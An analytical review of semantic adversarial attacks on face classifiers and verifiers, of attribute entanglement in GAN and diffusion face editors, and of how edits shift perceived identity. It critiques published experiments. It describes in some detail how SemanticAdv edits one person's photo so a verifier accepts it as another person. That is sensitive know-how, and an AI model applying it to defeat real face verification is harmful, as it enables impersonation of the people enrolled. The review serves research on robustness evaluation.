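There is still a good case for the design. The researchers never edited gender to attack the gender classifier, and when they attacked an age classifier, they edited gender and other attributes but not age. Adding glasses to a woman's face is no reason to relabel her as a man. For most of the Fader Network sets, the classifier also classified at least 81% of the images correctly after the worst of ten random edits, so blur from the editor is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy to 14% or 1%.

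The random edits are less reassuring if they were milder than the optimised ones. For nose shape, the attacker controls a single number. Ten random draws should cover its range fairly well, yet they changed the prediction for only about 10% of the images, while the search changed it for about 86%. If both used the same range, the values that fool the classifier would fill only about 1% of it for a typical image. It seems more likely that the search used values outside the range of the random draws. In the supplement, Fader Network attributes can vary from −3 to 3, although the yes-or-no labels correspond to 0 and 1. Editing a nose that far beyond the normal range could affect which gender people see.

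One could also defend the assumption that edits preserve the true label by taking that label to be the gender of the person photographed, which no edit can change. But the edits could then mislead human judges too, and we would learn little from the experiment about weaknesses particular to the classifier.

The main untested premise is therefore that perceived gender does not depend on the edited attributes. This is plausible for glasses, doubtful for nose shape and eyebrows, and probably false for a heavy moustache on a woman's face. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate in practice, which weakens the premise that only the requested attribute changed. They treat this difficulty as an obstacle to training good editors and do not measure its effect on the label.

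### Making a verifier accept the wrong person

Qiu and colleagues set a more demanding goal for their attack, SemanticAdv. Suppose the attacker has photographs of two women, Anna and Beth. The aim is to edit Anna's photograph until a face verifier accepts it as Beth. The program minimises

max{κ, distance between the embeddings of the edited image and Beth's photograph} + λ · roughness.

Here κ is the verifier's threshold, so bringing the embeddings closer has no further benefit once the pair matches. The roughness term, weighted by λ, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring parts of the edit.

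The researchers chose 1,280 people from CelebA and edited their faces with StarGAN, another conditional attribute editor. For each pair of people, they made 17 versions of the attack, each adding or removing one attribute. They call the 17 attributes "identity-preserving" because these mainly reflect facial expression and hair colour.

The supplement lists a broader selection of labels. Two are expressions (smiling and a slightly open mouth) and one is a hair colour (blonde). The other fourteen are wavy hair, bangs, a receding hairline, youth, chubbiness, eyeglasses, earrings, lipstick, heavy makeup, rosy cheeks, pale skin, bushy eyebrows, arched eyebrows and bags under the eyes. Earrings don't change who someone is, but making a face younger or chubbier can alter the proportions by which people recognise it, so the claim that these edits are "identity-preserving" needs evidence.

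### Why the named attribute did not do the fooling

Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of moving between Anna's original photograph and a version with, say, blonde hair. In *attribute interpolation*, the attacker controls one number, α, which sets how far the hair-colour value moves towards blonde:

attribute values = α · original values + (1 − α) · new values.

In *feature-map interpolation*, the attacker changes the editor's internal representation of the picture, a large block of numbers called a feature map. The editor computes one feature map with the original attribute values and another with the new ones. The attacker then mixes them, with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry:

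mixed map = β ⊙ original map + (1 − β) ⊙ new map.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The layer they used appears to have 512 × 28 × 28 entries, so the attacker has about 400,000 weights to adjust.

Suppose a feature map has only two entries, (0, 0) for the original and (1, 1) for the blonde version. One shared weight keeps the two entries equal, as in (0.5, 0.5). Separate weights can also produce (1, 0) or (0.2, 0.9), which correspond to no particular amount of blondeness. With 400,000 entries, the program can search far more of these combinations for one whose embedding is close to Beth's.

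On one recogniser, with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in a thousand, attribute interpolation succeeded in 0.08% of cases and feature-map interpolation in 100%. The 0.08% rate is no better than chance, since the recogniser accepts about 0.1% of different-person pairs at this threshold. At a stricter threshold, with a false match rate of one in ten thousand, the success rates were 0.00% and 99.45%.

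Another test in the supplement supports the same conclusion. The researchers submitted the ordinary edited images, without optimising the mixture, and counted a success if any of the 17 versions matched the other person. The success rate was between 0.08% and 0.31% on four recognisers at the looser threshold, and zero at the stricter ones. They conclude that the attack succeeds because of the adversarial perturbation added through interpolation.

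The choice of attribute also mattered little. At the looser threshold, the average success rate over the 17 attributes was at least 98.98% on each recogniser. Pale skin and a smile share no connection to what makes a face look like Beth's, so the attributes are a poor explanation for such uniform success.

At the stricter threshold, the choice of attribute did make a difference. Attributes such as arched eyebrows and a slightly open mouth succeeded less than half the time, while pale skin and eyeglasses did better. Qiu and colleagues infer that the recognisers are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. The way the attack works suggests another explanation. Changing the weights has no effect where the two feature maps are identical, and an edit to the whole face probably creates more differences between the maps than an edit to the mouth, so the weights can change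 more of the image. If so, the optimised mixture fools the recognisers, using differences that the attribute edit provides.

Joshi and colleagues' attacks on the gender classifier succeeded through the visible edits and whatever the editor changed along with them. They controlled only a few attribute values, and only one in their single-attribute attacks, so they had far less room than SemanticAdv to hide a pattern. Moving a face across a single boundary between "male" and "female" is also much easier than moving it close to one chosen person's embedding. Their attack therefore depends more on whether the visible edit changes the true label, while SemanticAdv has more in common with a traditional pixel attack.

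### What the user study measured

Qiu and colleagues recruited 77 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw an original photograph and an adversarial version side by side for two seconds, in random order, and then chose the more "reasonably-looking" image. They gave 2,620 answers in total.

For attacks made at the strictest threshold, participants preferred the SemanticAdv image to the original in 39.14% of trials, compared with 30.27% for a standard pixel attack. At the looser threshold, the SemanticAdv figure rose to 45.42%. If people could see no difference in quality, they would choose the adversarial image about half the time.

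The comparison supports the claim that SemanticAdv produces better-looking images than that pixel attack. It does not measure whether the edits preserve identity, since a flawless portrait of a stranger could still win half the trials. The examples shown from the study also involve only rosy cheeks, smiles and pale skin, which are among the attributes least likely to change who someone appears to be.

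The researchers could have tested identity with a similar set-up. They could have shown participants the edited image next to a different photograph of Anna, and separately next to one of Beth, and asked each time whether the two pictures showed the same person.

The verifier judged that the edited image and Beth's photograph show the same person. This is an error as long as the edited face doesn't depict Beth, even if it no longer looks like Anna. That is the best defence of SemanticAdv's design, because accidental identity drift could easily turn Anna into a stranger but is very unlikely to turn her into one particular woman chosen in advance. The near-zero success rate of the ordinary edits fits this.

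The optimised images need a separate check because the program is designed to move their embeddings towards Beth's, and it might do so partly by giving Anna some of Beth's visible features. A convincing portrait of Beth is unlikely, since both feature maps come from Anna's photograph, but the study doesn't test this. It also doesn't test whether the 17 edits still show Anna, as the name "identity-preserving" implies they do. The 0.08% doesn't show this either, because it measures how often the verifier accepted the edited face as somebody else, not how often it still recognised Anna.

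### What happens when any wrong name counts

The defence of SemanticAdv does not apply to attacks that count any change in the predicted identity as a success. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) applied Joshi and colleagues' method to a classifier that assigns a face to one of 307 people. They used AttGAN to edit age and counted every change in the predicted identity, which gave an attack success rate of 71.8% on 500 images. That figure would include any image in which the edit made the face look like a different person and the classifier stopped predicting the original identity.

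They assessed the images with FID and KID, which compare the overall statistics of a set of edited images with those of real ones. These measures can detect blur and unnatural faces, but an editor that replaced each person with an equally realistic stranger could still score well.

The problem is more obvious in one of Wang and colleagues' own attacks, which finds the regions that matter most to the classifier and replaces them with the corresponding parts of another person's image. The attack makes this swap in the noisy form of the images that a diffusion model uses. They explain that this works because identity features, such as the nose, eyes, chin and forehead, are usually in similar positions in different photographs. The variants of this attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. An image of Anna with parts of Beth's eyes and nose may no longer show Anna, so in some of these successes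 the classifier could have responded correctly to a changed face.

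## Why editing one attribute changes others

An attacker who asks an image editor for an older face may also get glasses, shorter hair and a heavier jaw. This tendency to change more than the requested attribute is called *attribute entanglement*, and it has several causes.

### Four causes of unrequested changes

Face generators learn from photographs in which some attributes tend to occur together, and they reproduce these *correlations in the training data*. *GANalyzer* (Fard, Mahoor and colleagues, 2023) generated about 100,000 faces, averaged the latent codes of the ones a classifier labelled "old", and turned the average code back into an image. The image showed an angry-looking man with glasses. The average "angry" face was also a man's. Fewer than 1% of the generated faces were angry women.

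*Overlapping directions* affect editors that change an attribute by moving a latent code. If the direction for age is not at right angles to the direction for gender, moving the code along one also moves it along the other. The overlap often comes from the training data, but it counts as a separate cause because an attacker can reduce it without retraining the generator.

*Imperfect reconstruction* happens during inversion, the search for a code that reproduces a real photograph. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, the paper that introduced InterFaceGAN. An older generator, PGGAN, gave poor results and tended to return Western faces even for photographs of Asian people. A newer generator, StyleGAN, did much better.

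The last cause is the *freedom of an optimiser*. A program that searches for an edit to satisfy a classifier may find a change its user did not intend. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs*, demonstrated this with pictures of one to four handwritten digits. They trained an editor to add a digit and judged its success with a classifier of latent codes. When this classifier counted every edit as a success, a separate image classifier found the extra digit in only 32% of the pictures that started with one digit, 31% of those with two and 64% of those with three. In the other cases the editor had in effect produced an adversarial example against its own classifier. Doubinsky and colleagues say that this rarely happens with faces. But an attacker's optimiser is designed to find such solutions, and the one in Qiu and colleagues'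 attack on face verifiers had about 400,000 weights to adjust.

Simple comparisons can separate some of these causes. Running the editor without requesting a change shows the reconstruction error alone. Comparing an ordinary edit with the attacker's optimised version shows what the optimiser added. Data correlations and overlapping directions are harder to tell apart, because the correlations often produce the overlap.

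### How overlapping directions mix attributes

In InterFaceGAN, an attribute's score is proportional to the projection of the code z onto that attribute's direction, which has length 1. Leaving out the constants, the scores for two attributes are

s₁ = n₁ · z and s₂ = n₂ · z.

Let attribute 1 be age and attribute 2 be gender, with higher scores for older and more male faces, and suppose that n₁ · n₂ = 0.4. The attacker ages the face by moving the code 3 units along n₁. The scores change by

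- age: 3 × (n₁ · n₁) = 3
- gender: 3 × (n₂ · n₁) = 1.2.

The generator draws its codes from a standard normal distribution, so each score has a standard deviation of 1 across random faces. A change of 1.2 would move a face from the middle of the gender distribution to about the 88th percentile.

To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtract from the age direction the part that lies along the gender direction:

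corrected direction = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂ = n₁ − 0.4 n₂.

With the same multiplier of 3, the changes are now

- age: 3 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 2.52
- gender: 3 × (0.4 − 0.4 × 1) = 0.

The gender score doesn't change, but the edit loses 16% of its effect on age. The attacker can make up for this by raising the multiplier to about 3.57, which moves the code 3.27 units from its starting point instead of 3. The distance needed grows quickly with the overlap. If n₁ · n₂ were 0.9, the code would have to move 2.3 times the original 3 units to age the face by the same amount.

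Moving the latent code a long way damages the rest of the face. Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well near the boundary between an attribute's two values, but that faces stopped looking like the same person once the code was more than about 5 units from that boundary. Removing an unwanted change in gender can therefore increase the risk of an unwanted change in identity if it requires a longer move.

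Their measurements for PGGAN show how large the overlaps are. The middle column gives n₁ · n₂ for each pair of directions, and the last column gives the correlation between the two attributes' scores in 500,000 generated faces.

| Attributes | Overlap of the directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
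| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

The two columns nearly match. They would be identical if the linear account were exact, because the correlation between two projections of a standard normal code equals the overlap of their directions. Pose and smile hardly overlap with any other attribute, while age, gender and eyeglasses all overlap with one another. Shen and colleagues trace these overlaps partly to the training photographs of celebrities, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

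In the paper's examples, ageing a face tended to make it male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The correction removed these side effects. To hold two attributes fixed, the editor has to subtract the edit direction's projection onto the plane containing both attributes' directions. Subtracting its projection onto each direction separately would overcorrect, because the age and gender directions also overlap. Given the measured overlaps, holding age and gender fixed while adding glasses reduces the effect of the edit by about 29%.

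These results suggest that in Joshi and colleagues' attack on a gender classifier, adding glasses may also have made women's faces look more male. The figure of 0.52 does not apply directly to their editors, which worked differently.

### Why the correction can fail

The correction keeps n₂ · z fixed, but the attribute people see in the picture can still change, because n₂ · z only roughly predicts it. Shen and colleagues' boundaries put more than 95% of clear-cut faces on the correct side, but accuracy over all the random faces fell to 84.2% for gender, 80.1% for eyeglasses and 75.3% for age.

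A more serious failure occurs in StyleGAN, which converts each random code into a second code, in a space called W, and generates the face from that. In W, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that included glasses but was almost at right angles to the glasses direction. Its projection onto the glasses direction was therefore close to zero, so subtracting that projection hardly changed the edit, and the older faces still had glasses.

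*Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search* (Han, Yang and Fu, 2021) reports the same problem and suggests two reasons for it. The first is that older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs. The second is that one fixed direction per attribute is too simple, because attributes combine differently in different faces. The direction that adds glasses to one face may not be quite right for another.

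They therefore calculate directions for each face. Given a code, an attribute classifier's gradient shows which small movement would raise that attribute's score fastest for this particular face. Han and colleagues mix the result with the usual fixed direction,

mixed direction = λ · fixed direction + (1 − λ) · direction for this face,

apply the projection correction to the mixed directions, move the code by 0.1 and calculate everything again. They use one value of λ for the attribute to be changed and another for the attribute to be held fixed.

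To compare settings, they edit many faces at increasing strengths. At each strength, they record the share of faces on which the requested attribute changed and the share on which the other attribute stayed the same. They then plot the second share against the first. A larger area under the curve means a better editor.

| Direction for the attribute to change | Direction for the attribute to hold fixed | Average area under the curve |
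|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 0.866 |
| Fixed | Calculated for this face | 0.900 |
| Calculated for this face | Calculated for this face | 0.839 |
| Three-quarters fixed | Calculated for this face | 0.903 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from working out what to avoid for each face. Relying entirely on the classifier's gradient for the requested change worsened the results, and in Han and colleagues' examples the requested attribute sometimes did not change at all. This fits Doubinsky and colleagues' warning, since attackers also make ordinary adversarial examples by following a classifier's gradient.

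Han and colleagues also asked 100 people which edits looked natural, changed the requested attribute and preserved one other attribute. Participants judged that 69.66% of the edits made with the new method met all three criteria, compared with 62.06% of those made with InterFaceGAN's corrected directions. The better method therefore still failed about three times in ten, even though participants judged the preservation of only one other attribute and did not judge identity.

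The Latent Transformer, an editor that Yao, Newson and colleagues (2021), in *A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos*, introduced, also lets the direction depend on the face. It computes

new code = w + α f(w),

where w is the code of the original face, α sets the strength and f is a small network that learns a direction for each code. Training rewards f for changing the requested attribute and penalises it for changing any of the other 39 labelled attributes or for moving the code far. When Yao and colleagues removed the penalty on other attributes, changing gender added a beard and changing age altered the mouth. When they removed the penalty on distance, the faces lost their identity.

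The Latent Transformer and two older methods were tested on 1,000 photographs at ten edit strengths. The results plot how well each method preserved other attributes and identity against the share of faces on which the requested attribute changed. This is fairer than comparing single scores, because an editor that barely changes the picture will preserve almost everything. All three methods did well when editing beard, gender and smile. For the remaining edits, the Latent Transformer preserved other attributes better at the same amount of requested change, and its identity scores were as good or better. However, the identity scores compare the edited face with the reconstructed face instead of the photograph, so they leave out any changes the reconstruction introduced.

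High preservation rates can also hide entanglement. In Doubinsky and colleagues' tests, when the Latent Transformer changed gender, it preserved seven other attributes about 98% of the time on average, so as many as one face in seven could have had an unrequested change to one of them. Makeup was not among the seven, and their examples show the Latent Transformer adding a lot of it when it turned men into women.

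### What unlabelled data cannot settle

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that training on photographs alone, however many, cannot guarantee that even a better generator will learn to keep age, gender and glasses separate.

Their theorem concerns a generator whose images depend on two or more independent factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d). They prove that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z, almost everywhere. A generator that uses f(z) as its code can produce the same images, equally often, as one that uses z.

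Suppose that z₁ controls age, z₂ controls glasses, and both are independent standard normal numbers. Define a new code by

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The numbers u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, but raising u₁ alone now makes the face older and adds glasses. We can't tell from images alone, however many we have, whether z or u is the "right" code, because both generators produce the same distribution of images.

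The theorem does not rule out learning separate attributes with the help of labels, as InterFaceGAN and the Latent Transformer do, or through *inductive biases*, which are assumptions built into a model that make it favour some solutions over others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally settle on the separated solution if real data have a suitable structure. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they could not reliably pick out the good models without labels.

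The experiment used small models of simple images, so it provides little evidence about how well a large modern editor separates attributes. The theorem still explains why a realistic generator can have badly entangled controls. Training for realism rewards the generator for producing the right images, and many different arrangements of the code can produce them.

### Checking each edit with human judges

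Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, asked whether skin colour itself causes errors in gender classifiers. They needed faces that differed only in skin colour, so they had to deal with entanglement directly.

In one study, researchers generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and paid people to rate each face for attributes such as gender, age, skin colour and hair length. From these ratings they calculated a direction for each attribute. InterFaceGAN uses a classifier's labels instead, but the researchers avoided these because a classifier that has learned to associate two attributes would pass the association on to the directions.

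They then adjusted every direction to be at right angles to the original directions of all the other attributes, which extends the projection correction to many attributes at once. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, but this effect was much less apparent afterwards. Skin colour hardly needed the adjustment.

The researchers used the adjusted directions to make 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set combined two skin colours, two hair lengths and two genders, and was meant to keep everything else the same. Human judges then rated all 8,000 images, with five people rating each attribute. These ratings, rather than the requested values, served as the true labels, so if the researchers had requested a woman and the judges saw a man, the image counted as a man.

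After the researchers removed images that looked fake or had an ambiguous gender, skin colour or hair length, 5,713 remained, so about 29% of the carefully constructed edits were unsuitable for the experiment. The remaining images still had some confounding, so the researchers used the ratings of the other attributes to adjust their estimates statistically. They could adjust only for what the judges had rated, and they suspect that earrings, which nobody had rated, affected the results.

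The checks changed the conclusion about why gender classifiers make errors. The classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women in ordinary photographs of members of parliament. On the matched faces, skin colour had no consistent effect, but the classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair. Few light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so the effects of skin colour and hair length could not be separated in that data set.

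Human checks on this scale are affordable. The study collected about 520,000 ratings in about ten hours at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total. However, the judges rated attributes of synthetic faces and were not asked whether two images showed the same person, which is a gap if the procedure is used to check attacks on face verifiers.

### Changes that belong to the requested attribute

People recognise old age partly by grey hair, so it seems odd to fault an editor for adding it when asked to make someone look older. An editor that kept every other visible property fixed could not age a face.

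During training, Yao and colleagues reduce the penalty for changing attributes that are correlated with the requested one. If the correlation in the training data is γ, they multiply the penalty by 1 − γ, to avoid penalizing changes to attributes that naturally occur together, such as "chubby" and "double chin". But a correlation does not show why two attributes occur together. A double chin is part of what makes a face look chubby, whereas an old face is just as old without glasses. If both pairs had a correlation of 0.4, the rule would reduce both penalties by 40%.

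In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) answers the same objection for medical images, where diseases often occur together, by separating two goals. *Simulation* tries to reproduce what usually happens, including the other changes that tend to come with an edit. *Control* tries to change one property while holding a list of others fixed. An editor can be good at simulation and bad at control. A realistic ageing simulation might well add glasses, but an experiment on how age affects a classifier needs control.

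Turning hair grey can change the true label if the label depends on hair colour, as it does for a hair-colour classifier but not for a face verifier. This matters more than whether grey hair is part of ageing.

### Diffusion and flow-based editors

The newest editors mostly use diffusion or *flow matching*, a related method in which a network learns to turn noise into an image step by step. They still change more than their users request, and there is some evidence that these changes follow correlations in the data. InterFaceGAN's measured overlaps do not apply to these editors because they describe one generator's latent space, and a user who types an instruction has no single direction to correct.

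Zhou provides the clearest evidence on correlations. Zhou used a diffusion model to add pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to chest X-rays, and tracked the probabilities that a classifier gave to 14 other findings. Without a constraint, the median drift in these probabilities was 0.46. Findings that often accompany effusion in real X-rays tended to drift more. When Zhou limited how much the other findings could change, the median drift fell to 0.20, while the effusion score rose almost as steadily as before (its rank correlation with the editing step was 0.88, compared with 0.90 without the limit).

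The same classifier guided the edits and measured the drift, so the constrained editor may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. Two radiology trainees, who did not know which method had made each image, agreed more closely with the intended order of severity when they judged the constrained edits. Their task did not test whether the other 14 findings had stayed the same.

Many individual examples show face edits changing attributes they were not meant to change. In *LatRef-Diff* (2026), the diffusion editor DiffAE shifts the direction of a person's gaze when it adds a smile. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) shows Qwen-Image-Edit altering a woman's appearance when the instruction was not about her. *VIBE* (2026) anticipates such side effects in the training pairs it generates with a diffusion model for its own editor. It discards pairs in which the apparent gender changed,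 or in which an edit unrelated to age changed the apparent age by more than three years. GAN-based editors still have this problem too. In comparisons in *AttDiff-GAN* (2026), two of them changed a person's gender while removing a smile. Papers that introduce new editors choose such examples to show the weaknesses of rival editors, so the examples show that these errors occur but not how often.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, measured how often edits changed attributes that the instructions didn't mention. They tested three recent editors, FLUX.2-dev (which uses a form of flow matching), Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, on 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. Each editor received 20 instructions per portrait, such as presenting the person as a senior executive or showing them thirty years later. None of the instructions mentioned race,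 skin colour or gender.

Two AI models that can compare images scored the 5,040 results. Their scores showed lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the images, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of the edits of White people.

Human ratings of 500 of these images support the pattern but suggest less skin lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin colour and 5 is the lightest, the AI judges' averages for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. The human averages ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, so people saw about a third as much lightening. For changes in apparent race and gender, the human and AI scores were similar.

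In a separate test with 50 occupations, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit shifted people towards the gender stereotypically associated with the job in 84% and 86% of cases.

This looks like the effect of correlations in training data, but Seo and colleagues warn that their experiment does not identify a cause. Identifying one would require testing editors trained on different data.

Editors also still make errors when they redraw the image. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 editors on pictures of simple geometric shapes, using instructions with exactly one correct result, such as recolouring a triangle. Its score is the number of correctly edited pixels divided by the number that either should have changed or did. An editor that recolours all 10,000 pixels of a triangle correctly but also alters 20,000 background pixels scores one third.

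The best editor, Nano Banana 2, averaged 17.1%, followed by GPT-Image-2 with 16.3%. InstructPix2Pix, an early diffusion editor, scored 0.3%. An editor can score low by failing to make the requested edit or by changing too much, although Xu and colleagues report that over-editing was pervasive. Slight shifts in colour also lower the score, even though they would not change anyone's identity. Still, the program that drew these pictures chose the shapes and colours at random, so a learned link such as the one between age and glasses is unlikely to explain changes to the background. More likely, the editors redraw the whole picture inexactly.

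Users of instruction-following editors can try to prevent unwanted changes by describing what should stay the same. Seo and colleagues put a description of the person's skin tone, facial structure, hair and other features before the original instruction. With FLUX.2-dev, the description lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for White people, on a scale from 1 to 5. The description also weakened the requested edit, as InterFaceGAN's projection did, lowering the score for carrying it out by an average of 0.43 points.

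## When edits to age, gender or expression change who is depicted

An editor that changes more than the requested attribute may also change who the picture shows. Whether it does depends on how "identity" is defined.

### Three senses of identity

The *source identity* of a picture is the person who was photographed. No edit can change it, because it is a fact about the picture's history. The *perceived identity* is the person people take the face to show. Two faces have the same *embedding identity* if the similarity of their embeddings reaches the face recogniser's threshold. Identity drift is an unrequested change in perceived identity.

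The person photographed, the person viewers recognise and the person a face recogniser matches are usually the same in an ordinary photograph, but an edit can make them differ. If an editor ages a photograph of a thirty-five-year-old woman by thirty years, she is still the person photographed, but nobody knows what she will look like at sixty-five, and many different older faces would be believable. A stranger may accept a face that her sister, who has watched their mother age, rejects. Whether the recogniser matches the edited image to the original may depend on its similarity threshold.

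If the editor instead gives her stubble and a heavier brow, strangers might take the picture for her brother, but a recogniser could still match it to her. A synthetic face has no source identity because nobody was photographed. We can still ask whether two synthetic images show the same person, but we have to rely on human judgement or a recogniser to decide.

People and face recognisers can disagree widely about whether an edit preserves identity. In *PRIVATEEDIT*, Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT turn CelebA photographs into professional headshots. The average similarity between the original and edited faces was only 0.39, yet ten raters gave the headshots 4.72 out of 5 for preserving identity. The paper's own method hides the face from the online editor and pastes the original back in afterwards, but even those pictures had an average similarity of 0.77.

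The choice of judges also matters. Ren and colleagues argue that strangers can compare a face with a reference photograph but may miss the subtle features that friends recognise someone by. In their preference study, only the subjects and people who knew them compared the edited pictures. These judges gave one overall preference that also covered image quality and how well the edit followed the instruction, so the results do not measure perceived identity alone.

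Perceived identity is the most useful standard for the true label in an attack on a verifier, because it allows a rejection to be either correct or mistaken. Using the source identity instead would count every rejection of an edited photograph as an error, even if the edited face looked like a stranger's, and using the verifier's own embedding would never count a rejection as an error.

### Whether a gender edit can preserve identity

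In *S2FGAN*, Yang, Hossain and colleagues (2020) describe a system that turns sketches into portraits and edits their attributes. They warn that editing an attribute while preserving identity "could be a paradox", because they see facial identity as a summary of facial attributes. On this view, turning a woman's face into a man's loses what they call the "feminine identity" of the original.

Looking feminine is a trait a woman shares with billions of others, and she can lose it and still be recognisable. A haircut also changes how someone looks without changing who they are. Friends can recognise an actress made up as a man because enough of her individual features remain. But people use the jaw and brow both to judge gender and to tell individuals apart, so a strong gender edit may remove some of what they need to recognise someone.

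Yang and colleagues avoid the paradox by assuming that an edit preserves identity if it can be undone and changes the listed attributes by the requested amounts. Write r for the original latent code and M(r, a) for the code after a change of size a. The first condition is

M(M(r, a), −a) = r.

An edit can meet both conditions and still show someone else. Let w be the direction for gender and u a direction that reshapes the jaw without affecting any listed attribute. If all the attribute directions are at right angles to one another, the edit

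M(r, a) = r + aw + au

changes the gender score by a and leaves the other listed scores alone. Applying it again with −a restores the original code. The edited face nevertheless has a different jaw. The conditions ensure that the original face can be recovered from the edited one, which doesn't mean that anyone would recognise it.

Researchers have labelled gender edits in opposite ways. *Can GAN-induced Attribute Manipulations Impact Face Recognition?* (Banerjee, Aggarwal and Ross, 2022) treats a photograph and its gender-edited version as the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) generates male and female versions of a synthetic face in three racial categories and treats the six results as six people. A verifier that classifies the male and female versions as different people is wrong under the first convention and right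 under the second. Neither team asked people whether the two versions looked like the same person.

### Thirteen edits, two editors and two recognisers

Banerjee and colleagues edited 13 attributes, one at a time, in 2,641 CelebA photographs of 853 people, using AttGAN and the later STGAN, which preserves more fine detail. Each edit switched an attribute to its opposite, so the gender edit gave women facial hair and men makeup. They then compared the edited images with the originals using two face recognisers, ArcFace and VGGFace.

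The table shows the false non-match rates at a false match rate of 1%.

| Edit | AttGAN, ArcFace | AttGAN, VGGFace | STGAN, ArcFace | STGAN, VGGFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 32% | 25% | 32% |
| Mouth slightly open | 38% | 32% | 21% | 26% |
| Age | 40% | 37% | 22% | 31% |
| Gender | 47% | 43% | 30% | 42% |
| Bangs | 57% | 35% | 23% | 28% |
| Eyeglasses | 98% | 52% | 31% | 39% |

The recognisers rejected a quarter to a third of the pairs before editing, so only increases above that rate could reflect the edits. Some STGAN edits lowered the rate, possibly because the researchers also compared edited images with the originals they were made from, which share the same pose and lighting. The lower rate can't mean that the edits made a woman look more like herself than her own photographs do.

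The damage from passing a photograph through AttGAN could account for the whole rise from 25% to 47% after its gender edits, so the rise is weak evidence that these edits often changed the person. The researchers ran the photographs through AttGAN without requesting any change and compared the reconstructions with one another. ArcFace rejected 49% of the same-person pairs. It rejected 46% when they compared the reconstructions with the gender-edited images.

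A second data set also provides little evidence that gender edits change identity more than other edits do. On 495 photographs of 100 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), ArcFace rejected 26% of the pairs after AttGAN's gender edits, compared with 17% for the originals. This was the smallest increase for any of the 13 attributes. The best evidence for an effect of gender comes from STGAN and VGGFace on CelebA, where gender edits produced the highest rejection rate, 42%.

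### Why the eyeglasses result points to a fault

ArcFace rejected 98% of the pairs after AttGAN's eyeglasses edits. Putting on glasses does not change who someone is. AttGAN might also have redrawn the rest of the face, but given the other results, this is unlikely to explain nearly all the rejections.

ArcFace rejected only 31% of pairs when STGAN made the same edit, and VGGFace rejected 52% of the AttGAN pairs, so the result depends heavily on both the editor and the recogniser. When Banerjee and colleagues loosened the threshold to a false match rate of 10%, ArcFace's rejections of the AttGAN pairs fell from 98% to 28%. The other 72% scored higher than nine out of ten different-person pairs, which would be surprising if AttGAN had made almost everyone look like a different person.

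The edited pictures also look faulty. AttGAN left visible artefacts when it tried to add glasses, and it only lightened the lenses or frames when it tried to remove them. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the edits severely changed the texture around the facial landmarks, the points that mark features such as the eyes. They don't know the exact cause, and they did not ask people whether the faces were still recognisable. If they were, ArcFace was wrong to reject them, but because of the artefacts rather than the glasses.

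### Fine-tuning on the person and masking the edit

*Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition* (Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to preserve identity when editing faces with diffusion models. The first extends DreamBooth, which fine-tunes an image generator on about ten photographs of one person. The extension adds 30 captioned examples of each attribute and a contrastive loss, which trains the model to keep matching images close together in its internal representation and others apart.

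The next table shows ArcFace's false non-match rates. The false match rate here is 0.01%, a much stricter setting than in the 2022 study.

| Edit | CelebA: DreamBooth | CelebA: new version | LFW: DreamBooth | LFW: new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 33% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| Old | 48% | 39% | 43% | 13% |
| Young | 41% | 37% | 40% | 12% |
| Female | 55% | 44% | 59% | 18% |
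| Male | 41% | 38% | 83% | 10% |
| Angry | 62% | 40% | 60% | 21% |
| Happy | 28% | 37% | 16% | 26% |

The new version did better on age, gender and anger, but worse on happiness. Some of the improvement may come from failed edits that left the face largely unchanged. On a third set of photographs, the researchers used LLaVA, an AI model that answers questions about images, to check whether the requested attribute was present. LLaVA detected it in only 25% of the new version's "old" images and 35% of its "male" images. These figures are rough, since LLaVA was right about only 59.3% of the attributes in labelled real photographs.

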